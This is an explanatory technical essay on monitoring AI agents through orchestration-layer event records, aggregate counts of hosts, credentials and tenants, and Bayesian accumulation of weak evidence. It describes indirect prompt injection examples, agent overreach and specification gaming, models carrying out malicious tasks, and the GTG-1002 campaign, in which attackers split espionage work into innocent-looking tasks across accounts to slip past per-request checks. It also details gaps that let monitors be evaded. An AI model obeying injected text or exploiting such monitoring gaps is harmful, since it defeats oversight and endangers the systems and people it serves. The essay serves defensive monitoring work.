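# Monitoring AI agents at the orchestration layer: hosts, ports, time windows, credentials and tenants

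## Agents, tools and the layer above them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that run commands, query databases, send emails or fetch web pages. Each request to a tool is a tool call. Agents can work with little human oversight, so someone has to notice when an agent scans a network, collects passwords or opens another customer's files.

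A prompt-level filter checks the content of each prompt, reply or tool call in isolation. An aggregate monitor checks counts, rates and links across a set of actions over time, such as how many machines an agent has contacted in the past hour or how many passwords it has fetched. Aggregate monitors exist because some harms consist of steps that each look ordinary. They fit naturally in the orchestration layer, the software above the model and its tools that starts agents, routes their tool calls and keeps their records.

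### From a request to a result

Calder Freight, an invented company, has forty servers. It rents its IT-management software, including the agent, from a service firm that runs the same software for many other companies. An administrator types, "List our servers and say what each one is for." The agent has one tool that looks up entries in Calder's register of machines and another that runs commands on a management machine inside Calder's network.

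Along with that sentence, the application sends the model a description of each tool, which gives its name, what it does and what arguments it takes. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the exchange into five steps: the application sends the prompt and the tool list; the model returns a tool call; code on the application's side runs it; the application sends the output back; and the model returns a final answer or further calls. The tool call is a short piece of structured text, here the name of the register tool and an argument meaning "all servers". Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the equivalent page for the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Another program has to read the model's text and act on it before anything happens to Calder's machines.

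Suppose the register returns forty entries, eleven of which give no purpose. The application adds this result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model requests eleven calls to the command tool, each of which connects to one server and checks what is running there. These calls may arrive as one batch, since a single response can carry several. The results go back to the model, which writes the table for the administrator, and the loop ends. Producing the table took twelve tool calls and connections to eleven machines.

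*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same loop in eight stages. In this version, one component, the client, collects the list of tools, assembles the prompt, executes the tools and delivers the reply. Nearly all traffic between the user, the model and the tools passes through the client, so it is an obvious place to keep a record.

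According to Anthropic, customers write and run the tools behind the vast majority of tool traffic. For a few common jobs, such as running shell commands or editing files, Anthropic publishes the format of the call, but the customer's application still runs the tool. Web search, web fetching and code execution instead run on Anthropic's own servers, where one request can trigger several searches without involving the customer's application. The application usually learns what ran and what came back only afterwards.

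### The orchestration layer and its records

Terms for the software around a model vary. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools; larger systems add software that orchestrates several sub-agents. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) uses "harness" for the runtime around a model, with coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code as examples. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) defines orchestration as the "execution-time control plane", which brings together routing, delegated identities, tool permissions, approvals and telemetry. It also gives a caution relevant to monitoring, that this layer can enforce only rules that a program can judge from the context it has at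 run time.

*AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) divides the stack more finely. It places a separate control layer, which can intervene while the agent is running, between orchestration and the model, and it treats logs and traces as passive. The difference between intervening and recording matters more than where the layers are divided. A monitor that reads logs after the fact can raise an alarm, but it has to sit in a tool call's path to hold the call back.

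OpenAI's *Tracing* illustrates what such records contain. A session holds the agent's conversation and work, a turn is one cycle of work within the session, and each turn is divided into steps. For a tool call, the trace includes the tool's name, the arguments, the result when available, the start and end times, the outcome, and the agent or subagent that made the call. In OpenAI's worked example, one turn of 97 seconds contains three agents, eleven model responses and ten tool calls. Six of the ten calls are agents managing one another (starting a subagent, sending it input, waiting for it), and only four do other work. Turning traces into event records therefore involves deciding which tool calls to count.

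OpenAI builds each of these traces after the turn ends, so a monitor that has to act mid-turn would need the live session events instead. The documented fields also include no separate entry for the machine a command reached or the credential it used. A monitor has to extract those from the command text or its result, if they appear there at all.

A record is also of little use if nobody can tell whose action it describes. The principal is the user, account, agent or service to which a record attributes an action. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), national cyber agencies from five countries recommend that developers make each agent a distinct principal, with its own keys or certificates, and that operators deny agents write access to the logs. If ten agents at Calder share the administrator's login instead, the payroll server's log attributes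 all their actions to the administrator.

### Hosts, ports, credentials, tenants

Some of the vocabulary comes from network security and some from business software.

- A host is any machine with an address on a network. Calder's payroll server, at 10.0.4.17, is a host.
- A port is a numbered entrance on a host, usually belonging to one service. Port 22 conventionally takes remote logins, and port 443 takes encrypted web traffic.
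- A port scan is a series of connection attempts that finds out which ports answer, on one host or many. Trying ports 1 to 1,000 on the payroll server is a scan, and so is trying port 22 on every address that begins 10.0.4.
- A credential is a password, key, token or certificate that grants access. The agent logs in to Calder's servers with a read-only key.
- A tenant is one customer organisation whose data a shared system keeps apart from everyone else's. Calder is a tenant of the service firm, and so is a bakery chain whose server register sits in the same database.
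- An account is the registered identity under which a person or program uses a service. The administrator's login at the service firm is an account, and she could hold two.
- A session is one continuous run of an agent with its own context. Listing the servers is one session; a new job tomorrow would start another, perhaps with no memory of today's.

By these definitions, the agent's eleven connections are a small port scan if they all go to port 22. They are also a reasonable way to do what the administrator asked.

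### Five vantage points

One of the eleven commands connects from the management machine to port 22 on the payroll server, logs in with the read-only key and reads the list of running services. A monitor could observe this from five vantage points, and the records differ a good deal between them.

| Vantage point | What a monitor there can record | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The request, the text of the command, the output that came back, and the service firm's account | What the command did between starting and finishing; anything that never passed through the model |
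| Orchestration layer | The call and its result, with the user, tenant, session, agent and task, and any key that the layer supplied | Side effects of the command; agents that other firms run |
| Host (the management machine) | The process that started, the files it opened, the connection it made | The administrator's request and the reason for the command |
| Network | Source, destination, port, time and volume of traffic | Encrypted content; which of several agents on the machine was responsible |
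| Target system (the payroll server) | A login with the read-only key from the management machine, and what it read | The request; attempts on every other server |

The gaps matter most when one tool call performs many actions. For example, a command that loops over 256 addresses appears as one tool call in the orchestration layer's records but produces 256 connection attempts on the network. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside an agent system's monitoring boundary, and recommend several independent monitoring systems that check the agents' reports against system logs.

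The provider and the orchestration layer both handle the text of every tool call in the Calder job, but they belong to different organisations. The orchestration layer belongs to the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent, which in this case is the service firm. The layer can record every call its own agents make and every result, and it can tie each to a user and a tenant. It has no record of what the same user does through another firm's product.

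The model provider can compare accounts across the many deployers it serves, but it receives only what passes through the model. When customers run their own tools, Anthropic receives each tool's description and the result the customer's code returns, but never the code itself. If the service firm's software trims a result before returning it, the provider gets the trimmed version. The accounts can also mislead, because Calder, the bakery chain and every other tenant may look to the provider like one customer, the service firm.

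*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor, designed for the provider, that compares each new request with related activity from other accounts. Its motivating case is an operation against thirty victims that Anthropic identified by combining evidence from separate agent sessions. A monitor at the orchestration layer would not have helped because the attackers ran their own orchestrator. Deployer-side monitoring helps only when the deployer is honest; otherwise, detection is left to the provider and the targets.

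A provider that hosts the agent's sessions on its own platform, as OpenAI does with the sessions it traces, also holds the orchestration records.

### Misuse, hijacking and overreach

A customer, or someone posing as one, could misuse Calder's server list. Someone who has stolen the administrator's login might want the list to plan a break-in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an insider who asks an agent to install a security patch on all machines and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow both actions, so it carries them out.

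Even if the administrator is honest, the data an agent reads may contain hostile instructions. Suppose the description field of one entry in Calder's register contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it to gather the passwords stored on each server. An agent that obeys has been hijacked by text it read, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches a mailbox and gets back an email containing a claim that the search failed and a request to delete the "Project" folder. The hostile instruction came from a tool result, and the user wrote nothing suspicious.

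The agent might also exceed its task unprompted, with nobody hostile involved. It finds eleven blanks in the register, treats the whole register as unreliable and starts trying every address it can reach, including some that belong to the bakery chain. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. They call this specification gaming, because the agent meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the purpose.

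NIST makes similar distinctions. It lists indirect prompt injection separately from the risk that an uncompromised model pursues a misaligned objective, and it asks respondents to leave out the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. Separating the cases helps in choosing a remedy, since suspending an account does nothing about a poisoned register. Telling them apart through monitoring is harder. At Calder, overreach would quickly show up as contact with hosts beyond the forty in the register, and the hijacked agent would show up as a run of password reads. But the thief with the stolen login could exactly match the honest job's twelve calls and eleven hosts, so detecting the theft would require other evidence, such as where the login came from or what the account did next.

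### Recall and false positives

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose the service firm's monitor reviews 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are harmful. It flags 15 of the harmful sessions, a recall of 75%, and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5%. The firm's staff then have 64 alerts to read, and more than three quarters of them are false because harmless sessions are far more common than harmful ones.

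Both figures depend on what counts as a case. Brown and colleagues measure recall over campaigns, where a campaign is a set of actions that serve one aim, perhaps across many sessions and accounts. They count a campaign as caught if the monitor denies any harmful request in it, so a long campaign gives the monitor many chances to catch it. Their false positive rate is measured over individual conversations, as the share of harmless ones in which the monitor refuses at least one request.

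The comparison was a standard monitor, which reads one agent's context at a time. It caught essentially every attack inside a single context, at a false positive rate of 0.05 per session. At that rate, a provider with a million harmless sessions a day would wrongly flag fifty thousand of them.

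## Why some harms show only in the aggregate

Calder Freight's service firm could use a filter that checks each of the agent's tool calls and blocks the harmful ones. That may be enough to stop a command that wipes a server. But however good the filter is, it can fail to stop a network scan, because each call in a scan can be harmless on its own.

### The argument and where it can fail

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

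1. Some harms are properties of a set of actions. One connection, for example, cannot be a scan.
2. A prompt-level filter receives one member of the set at a time and keeps no memory of the others.
3. So the filter cannot compute the property, and cannot tell a harmful set from a harmless one.

Suppose Calder's agent has a tool that takes no arguments. Each call connects to port 22 on the next address in a list that the tool itself keeps, so every call has the same text. In one session the agent calls the tool once, to check that a server is up. In another it makes 4,000 calls and ends up with a list of every machine in the address range that accepts remote logins. The filter receives the same input all 4,001 times, so it must either allow both the check and the scan or block both. A more capable model inside the filter would not change this, but a counter that stores one number could easily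 distinguish the two sessions.

Real tool calls usually name an address, so their texts differ a little. A filter with the right list could therefore block calls to addresses that are off limits. But if the agent is allowed to contact each address for some good reason, no single call's text shows the total of 4,000.

A filter whose verdicts vary at random also has this problem. Suppose it flags this call one time in a thousand. It would then have about a 98% chance of flagging at least one of the 4,000 calls, but a thousand administrators who each made four honest checks would set off just as many flags on average. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to count the flags by session, which is a form of aggregate monitoring.

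The second premise is the weaker one. When a single command loops over many addresses, the whole set appears in one text, where a filter can find it. An agent's prompt also grows as it works. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran nine language models as agents on a test computer. About 95% of the tokens in most runs were input, because each step repeated the full history. A check that reads such a prompt in full therefore covers the whole session so far. The argument is strongest when the set is spread over several sessions or accounts, because then no single prompt contains all of it. The cross-account monitor of Brown and colleagues is an attempt to handle that case.

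The first premise also covers two situations that call for different methods. In a scan, a single connection does no harm but the whole set does, so the monitor has to count connections. In a password theft, reading the first password may already be part of the crime. But administrators read passwords all day, and only the surrounding actions show whether a read is theft or routine work, so the monitor has to weigh those actions as evidence.

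### How weak evidence adds up

As an invented example, suppose a hijacked agent reads a stored key in 60% of its steps and an honest maintenance agent does so in 50%. A key read is then 1.2 times as likely under misuse as under honest work, a number called the likelihood ratio. A ratio this low is almost useless to a filter, because blocking every key read would stop half of the honest agent's steps along with 60% of the hijacked agent's.

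The firm learns more from several key reads than from one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of misuse after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by its likelihood ratio. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply, so thirty key reads with a ratio of 1.2 each have a combined ratio of 1.2 to the power of 30, or about 237. The table starts from the service firm's 20 harmful sessions in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 49.

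| Independent key reads | Combined ratio | Chance that the session is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 11% |
| 20 | 38 | 44% |
| 30 | 237 | 83% |

The result depends heavily on how common harmful sessions are. If only one session in 10,000 is harmful, a session with the same thirty key reads has about a 2% chance of being harmful.

The ratio of 237 also depends on all thirty steps being key reads. The hijacked agent does something other than read a key in 40% of its steps, against 50% for the honest one, so each such step has a ratio of 0.8 and is evidence of honesty. A typical run of thirty hijacked steps contains eighteen key reads and twelve other steps, and multiplying their ratios gives only about 1.8. The monitor would need around 270 typical steps to reach 237. If a monitor adds up only the suspicious actions, every long session will eventually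 look hijacked, even when the agent is honest.

Then there is independence. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, once it is settled whether the session is honest, one action gives no further information about the next. Agents violate this all the time. A server times out, the agent retries the same read twenty-nine times, and the log holds thirty events that came from one decision. Their combined ratio is still about 1.2. If the thirty reads came instead from five separate decisions, with six reads each, the ratio would be 1.2 to the power of 5, or about 2.5. The correct rule judges each action in the light of all the earlier ones:

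$$\text{ratio} = \prod_{i=1}^{30} \frac{P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, \text{misuse})}{P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, \text{honest})}$$

Here each *a* is one action. Once a retry loop has started, the next retry is nearly certain under either hypothesis, so its factor is close to 1 and it adds almost no evidence.

Dependence between actions can also help the monitor. Suppose honest agents read a stored key in 10% of sessions and, independently, export a customer table in 10%. Hijacked agents also do each in 10% of sessions, but always together. Either action alone has a ratio of exactly 1, so no filter could use it to tell hijacked sessions from honest ones. The pair occurs in 1% of honest sessions and 10% of hijacked ones, a ratio of 10.

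### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation that it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The attackers targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

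The attackers had built software that connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to common security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. It did this through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools. After a person entered a target, Claude divided the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a credential worked, and gave them to sub-agents. Each task, in Anthropic's words, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also passed the work off as defensive security testing.

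The agents first mapped the systems of several targets in parallel, with a separate context for each, and catalogued hundreds of services. They looked for weaknesses and tested them, and a person then approved the break-in. Once inside, they collected credentials and tried them on other systems to learn which ones each credential opened. Finally, they queried databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

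At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second and corrected the figure a day later, which matters to anyone choosing a threshold. A person could not type requests at the corrected rate, but the rate is much weaker evidence that the agent was attacking anyone, because legitimate agents also send calls in batches.

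Anthropic says only that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection" of the campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, gave somewhat more detail in sworn testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Its detection systems include classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which match known patterns in text or files. One of these systems triggered a human investigation, but Graham did not say which.

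The case is good evidence that investigators needed the whole pattern to understand what was going on, but weaker evidence that an aggregate monitor raised the alarm. The phrase about sustained activity would fit a monitor that counted related activity and alerted at a threshold. It would also fit a classifier or YARA rule that checked one text at a time and fired because a long campaign had given it thousands of chances to find a match.

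### Why Anthropic had to rebuild the pattern

The attackers' own software held the orchestration logic. It tracked the state of each attack, decided when to move to the next phase and combined results from many sessions. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, described building this software as the hardest part of the operation and the part that depended most on people.

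Graham told the House of Representatives that the group used many accounts, had separate instances of the model work on parts of the attacks against different targets, and took steps to hide where the traffic came from. He said the parts often looked benign and formed a pattern of malicious behaviour only when put together. Anthropic had a large number of sessions and no label to link them, so its investigators had to work out which events belonged to the same campaign before they could count anything. They spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as they found them.

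Some of the evidence shows only when many prompts are viewed together. Graham cited the operators' working pattern as part of the evidence for a Chinese group, because they kept to the Chinese workday, took lunch breaks and observed national holidays. Anthropic also compared the volume of data going into the model with the amount of text coming out, and took the large gap as a sign that the model was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

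The claim that every task looked legitimate deserves some scepticism, though. Anthropic's own outline of one database theft includes extracting password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) and creating a backdoor account, which don't look like ordinary office work. Both are normal in authorised security testing, which is what the operators said they were doing, and a filter strict enough to refuse them would also have turned away honest testers. It is debatable whether that would have been a bad trade-off. Claude also kept updated files for the attackers listing discovered services, harvested credentials and progress. Each file recorded a good part of the operation in one place, where a content check might have detected it. Anthropic doesn't say whether any monitor read them.

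### What outsiders could not check

Security researchers complained that the account gave them little they could use. Companies that describe an intrusion commonly publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that others can look for in their own logs, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, said that this left nothing to act on, and that the techniques were off-the-shelf and already had detections. A consultant made much the same complaint in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it.

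A commentary in SC Media added that Anthropic had not explained how it attributed the campaign, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution at the time. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, now has an entry for the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's account and is not an independent check on it.

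The criticism is fair but incomplete. Indicators would have let other organisations search for the same group, although an operation that relied mostly on common tools may have left few distinctive ones. People outside the company also do not know how many accounts the group used, how many hosts each one touched, over how many days, or which signal fired, so they cannot work out whether a limit on distinct hosts would have stopped the campaign early or missed it entirely.

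Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes indicators for several groups. It also describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware after security products detected it, which suggests that published indicators may become outdated faster than they used to. According to Anthropic, the way of working it documented in November 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One criminal group used similar techniques against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating a single successful approach with small adjustments for each target. The group could change its tools, but defenders could still count how many companies it targeted in that time.

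### Five controls compared

Firms already use other controls that examine more than a single text, or don't examine text at all. A trajectory monitor reads the sequence of steps in one agent's session. A rate limit caps the number of requests in a period, and access control checks whether a principal has permission to use a resource.

| Control | Input | Memory | When it acts | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
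| Prompt-level filter | The content of one prompt, reply or tool call | None | Before the action | A harmful set of ordinary-looking calls |
| Single-session trajectory monitor | The steps of one agent's run, in order | That session | During the run or soon after | Work divided among sessions or accounts |
| Rate limit | The number of requests from an account or key | A counter over a short period | When the count reaches the cap | Slow activity; activity shared among many accounts |
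| Access control | The principal, the resource and the permission | The current permissions | Before the action | Harmful use of access that the principal really has |
| Aggregate monitor | Records of many actions, sessions or accounts | Hours to months of events | Once enough events have accumulated | A single harmful action; events that it fails to link |

A rate limit comes closest to an aggregate monitor, but it normally counts requests without recording what they reach, so 4,000 calls to one server and one call to each of 4,000 servers produce the same count. In the GTG-1002 case, the group also had many accounts, so the rate on any one of them may have been low even if the total was high. The victims' access controls had a different weakness. The attackers logged in with credentials they had stolen, and the systems were working as designed when they accepted them.

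Tian and colleagues tested monitors that read one session, using agents that were given 52 malicious computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing stored keys. A second model judged each run step by step, and a task counted as caught if that model flagged it at any point. Recall was typically between 65 and 85%, mainly because low-level actions carry little context. In one task, the agent had to covertly gather a user's pictures for later theft, but its commands only made a folder and copied image files into it. A monitor judged the run harmless when it received only the commands, but flagged the task when it also received the agent's written reasoning.

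Performance rose by up to 13% with a small-scale form of aggregation, in which the monitor summarised each interaction in a single run and then combined the summaries into a report on the overall pattern. The models tested were from 2025 and earlier. Newer monitors probably do better, as the near-perfect single-context result of Brown and colleagues suggests, though that result was on different tasks. But reading one session better does not help a monitor find evidence in another session.

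### What filters do better

Filters can act before any harm occurs, while an aggregate monitor with a limit of fifty hosts allows the first fifty connections by design. That is usually tolerable for a scan. But if a hijacked agent deletes Calder's payroll database with a single command, a monitor that waits for a pattern can only record the loss. A filter in the path of the call could block the command. Access control could too, but only if the agent didn't need permission to delete databases for its work.

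Filters also need no stored history. The service firm doesn't have to keep months of records about what its customers' agents did, protect those records or decide which of them belong together. It can run a hundred copies of the filter side by side without shared memory. A filter checks a new account's first call as closely as an old account's millionth, whereas an aggregate monitor has no history to use when an account is new.

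The best argument for filters, though, is that people often say what they want. Tian and colleagues also tested openly malicious prompts, such as requests for fake news or for instructions to make drugs. Acting as chatbots, five of the nine models refused between 92 and 100% of them. The models refused on their own, without a separate filter, but they relied on the same information a filter would use, the text of the request. The test monitors also did better on these prompts than on the computer tasks. A count of actions can't provide this kind of evidence because it doesn't record purpose.

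The same experiment gives a reason to keep a separate filter even when the model is well trained. Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 4% of the openly malicious prompts as a chatbot and 21% as an agent with a terminal. The tasks were worded the same way in both settings, so a separate check on the request would have had the same text to examine.

The service firm can use both. Its filter can block obvious cases immediately and pass its scores for the rest to the aggregate monitor as one more source of weak evidence. The firm should be careful about multiplying those scores together, because thirty verdicts from one filter share that filter's errors.

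## Turning tool calls into events that can be counted

To count the hosts an agent contacts, a monitor must identify which host each tool call reached and which agent was responsible. The text of the call may contain neither. The service firm therefore converts tool calls into events, each of which records a single action using the same set of fields.

### The event record

Suppose Calder's administrator asks for her server list again, and this time the agent hands the checks to a sub-agent. The firm's software names the main agent "lister" and the sub-agent "checker". The first six calls of the job produce these events:

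| Call | Time | Principal | Parent agent | Session | Target host and port | Credential | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | lister | none | 101 | register, 443 | reg-3 | read register | 40 entries |
| 2 | 09:14:09 | lister | none | 101 | none | none | start agent | checker started |
| 3 | 09:14:15 | checker | lister | 102 | 10.0.4.17, 22 | ro-7 | remote login | success |
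| 4 | 09:14:15 | checker | lister | 102 | 10.0.4.22, 22 | ro-7 | remote login | success |
| 5 | 09:14:16 | checker | lister | 102 | 10.0.4.31, 22 | ro-7 | remote login | timed out |
| 6 | 09:14:47 | checker | lister | 102 | 10.0.4.31, 22 | ro-7 | remote login | success |

Every event also has an account and a tenant, which here are always the administrator's login and Calder. The checker has its own session because it works in its own context.

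The monitor can now count events without reading any text. The checker made four login attempts on three hosts with one key, and one attempt timed out. Call 2 reached no host, so it doesn't add to these counts, but it shows that the lister is responsible for the checker.

The credential column holds an identifier that the firm assigned to the key, never the key itself, because a log full of working keys would be worth stealing. In the host column, a server can appear under a name and several addresses, and the monitor will count it as several hosts unless the firm maps them all to one. The monitor can also mistake two servers for one. Addresses that begin with 10 are private, so any company can use them internally, and the bakery chain may have its own server at 10.0.4.17. A monitor that covers both tenants therefore has to count pairs of tenant and host.

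### Three commands, one event

Each of these commands lists the services running on the payroll server:

```
ssh 10.0.4.17 systemctl list-units
ssh payroll "systemctl list-units --type=service"
python3 check_services.py payroll
```

The first gives the server's address and the second its name. The third runs a script that the agent wrote earlier, which opens the same kind of connection. A filter that searches for the address would find only the first command. Converted to events, all three become a remote login by the checker to port 22 on 10.0.4.17 with key ro-7. The monitor counts one host whether the agent runs one of the commands or all three. The wording and language of the administrator's request don't affect the count either.

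But an event leaves out most of what happened. Listing the services and copying the payroll file could both appear as "remote login". The firm can define finer action types, but then it has to sort more commands correctly. It can also store the full text elsewhere and put a reference to it in the event, so an investigator can look it up after an alert.

Zhang and colleagues propose a similar record for the documents an agent retrieves. They would log each document's identifier and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes, and use them to find documents that keep appearing alongside safety violations. But much of what they would log to guard against prompt injection is content, such as the raw prompt and the retrieved text, which is useful for filtering but hard to count.

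### Parsing a command or observing its effects

Calls to some tools are easy to convert into events. If the firm gave the agent a "list services" tool with one argument for the host, the software could copy the target from the call. But administrators want agents that can handle jobs nobody planned for, so the command tool accepts any shell command, and something has to work out what each command does.

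One way is to parse the text before the command runs. For `ssh 10.0.4.17`, a parser can take the address from the command and assume port 22, the default, unless a settings file on the management machine specifies another. For `ssh payroll`, it also has to look up which address the name had at that moment. With the Python script, the text of the call contains no port or connection, so the parser would have to find the script and work out what it does, which no parser can do for every possible program. The script might also read its targets from another file.

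A parser that fails should still produce an event, with "unknown" as the target. If it produces nothing, an agent that runs only scripts will appear to have contacted no hosts. The firm can also use the share of unknown targets in each session to judge how far to trust the host count.

The other way is to run the command and observe its effects. A sensor on the management machine can record every process that starts and every connection the process opens, and it would record 10.0.4.17 and port 22 for all three commands. If one command opens many connections, the sensor also records each of them, which a record of the tool call alone might not show. But the sensor identifies processes rather than agents, and ten agents may be running commands on that machine at once. The orchestration layer therefore has to record which process it started for which call, so that the monitor can match the two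 sets of records. Observation also comes too late to prevent a connection, whereas a parser lets the firm refuse a command if the parser recognises its target.

A stronger reason to observe effects is that some actions have no tool call behind them. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, describe a malicious add-on for Claude Code that researchers at their company, Datadog, reproduced in a controlled test. Preparing the add-on's text for the model triggered a command that fetched a login token and sent it to the attacker. The model refused to use the add-on, but only after the token had been sent. A log of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls would have shown the refusal but not the theft. Datadog sells agent monitoring, and the article reports no detection rates, but the example doesn't depend on them.

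### Attribution when an agent borrows someone's rights

Each event must be attributed to a principal, and often several are plausible. When an agent uses an administrator's login, the target system's log records only the administrator. Levine and colleagues found that even code that runs before a developer has typed a prompt can be recorded as the developer's own activity, because it uses the developer's credentials.

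Their remedy is to keep three identities separate: the person or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the principal that the receiving system authenticated. In Calder's job, these are the administrator, the checker and the account that owns the read-only key. The payroll server can supply only the last. The orchestration layer can supply the other two, provided it assigned the checker's identifier itself rather than accepting one the agent reported.

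Shared service accounts (logins that belong to a program instead of a person) cause a similar problem. If every agent at the service firm uses the same account, the logs on customers' servers record all their activity under one identity.

The Model Context Protocol, the standard for linking models to tools, was designed around a person at a screen. In an August 2026 roadmap quoted in *From Humans at the Screen to Processes in the Cloud* (2026), the protocol's maintainers describe the current authorisation model as one where a human clicks approval in a browser. They say callers are increasingly agents that run in the cloud, act for users who are offline, or pass narrower permissions to sub-agents. Their planned work includes token exchange, in which an agent trades a user's access token for a new one that can name both the user and the agent acting for her. They are also discussing a way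 for a client to prove that a human is present. Both were still plans as of that roadmap, but they would improve a monitor's records as well as access control.

### How the choice of principal changes the count

The choice of principal matters a great deal when an agent starts sub-agents. Suppose the lister starts 20 sub-agents and each contacts 10 different hosts. The monitor raises an alert when a principal has contacted more than 50 hosts.

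| Count grouped by | Events in the group | Distinct hosts | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | One sub-agent's | 10 | No |
| Parent agent | All 20 sub-agents' | 200 | Yes |
| Shared service account | 40 honest jobs with 11 different hosts each | 440 | Yes, wrongly |

The monitor cannot get the parent's figure by adding up the sub-agents' figures. If *H*₁ to *H*₂₀ are the sets of hosts that the sub-agents contacted, the parent's breadth is the size of their union:

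$$B_{\text{parent}} = |H_1 \cup H_2 \cup \dots \cup H_{20}|$$

If 20 sub-agents each check ten hosts, their totals add up to 200. The number of distinct hosts is also 200 if all the hosts are different, but only 10 if every sub-agent checked the same ten. So the monitor has to keep the identities of the hosts, or a compact summary of them that it can merge across sub-agents, and not only a total for each sub-agent.

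Sub-agents can also start sub-agents. Say the lister starts four team leaders and each starts five workers, which again makes 20 workers with 10 hosts each. A worker's event names its team leader as the parent, so the monitor has to follow the links upwards to reach the lister. It's simpler if each event also contains the top agent's identifier. If the software fails to record who started one of the team leaders, the job splits into groups of 150 and 50 hosts, and only the larger one triggers an alert. If it loses all four links, there are four groups of 50 and no alert.

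The firm should store all the identifiers in each event and count at several levels, because each level serves a different purpose. Grouping by sub-agent helps an investigator find the one that misbehaved, while grouping by the top agent measures what the whole job reached. Grouping by administrator would also catch a job that she split into ten requests, but if she split it between two accounts, the monitor would first have to link them. Counting at more levels uses more memory and makes legitimate work more likely to cross a limit.

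### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Firms that don't want to invent their own log format can use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, mainly so that engineers can find faults. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Spans nest to form a trace, so a sub-agent's tool call can sit inside the sub-agent's span, which sits inside the parent's. A monitor can use this nesting to identify the parent agent.

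The standard's conventions for generative AI set the field names. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, these conventions were still in "Development" status in May 2026, so they could change. One release had already renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry advises existing software not to switch to the new names by default, so two agents at the same firm may use different names for the same field. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, documents how to convert the names before the data reaches its product. It notes that Claude Code already fills in several of the standard fields, including those for the conversation and the tool name.

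OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the span for a tool execution to record the operation's name and, if there was an error, its type. It recommends including the tool's name, description and type, and the call's identifier. The arguments and result are optional, and the convention warns that both may contain sensitive information. By default, then, the span for the checker's login to the payroll server records that an agent ran the command tool at 09:14:15. A monitor could use such spans to count tool calls but not hosts.

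Turning on argument recording would give the firm the command text, but the firm would still have to parse it. The convention for tool calls has no fields for the target host, port, user, tenant or credential. Some developers add them. TurboMCP, a kit for building tool servers, defines its own fields for tenant and user, but the names are specific to that kit, so a monitor that handles several kits has to know each one's names.

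OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes a server address and port, but these refer to the AI service that the application calls, not the machine that the agent's tool reaches. A monitor that counted distinct server addresses could therefore report one host for a scan of the whole network.

Privacy is a good reason for leaving content out by default. For production systems where privacy matters, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access rules, and putting a reference to it in the span. The firm could extract the host, port and credential identifier when it stores the content, so the counter never needs access to the text.

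Sampling, another habit from fault-finding, makes counts too low. Engineers often keep only a fraction of traces, because a tenth of them usually contains enough examples of a fault. If the 20 sub-agents each have their own trace and the firm keeps 10% of traces, on average two traces remain, covering 20 of the 200 hosts. An aggregate monitor needs every event, even if the firm discards the rest of the trace.

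### Gateways for the Model Context Protocol

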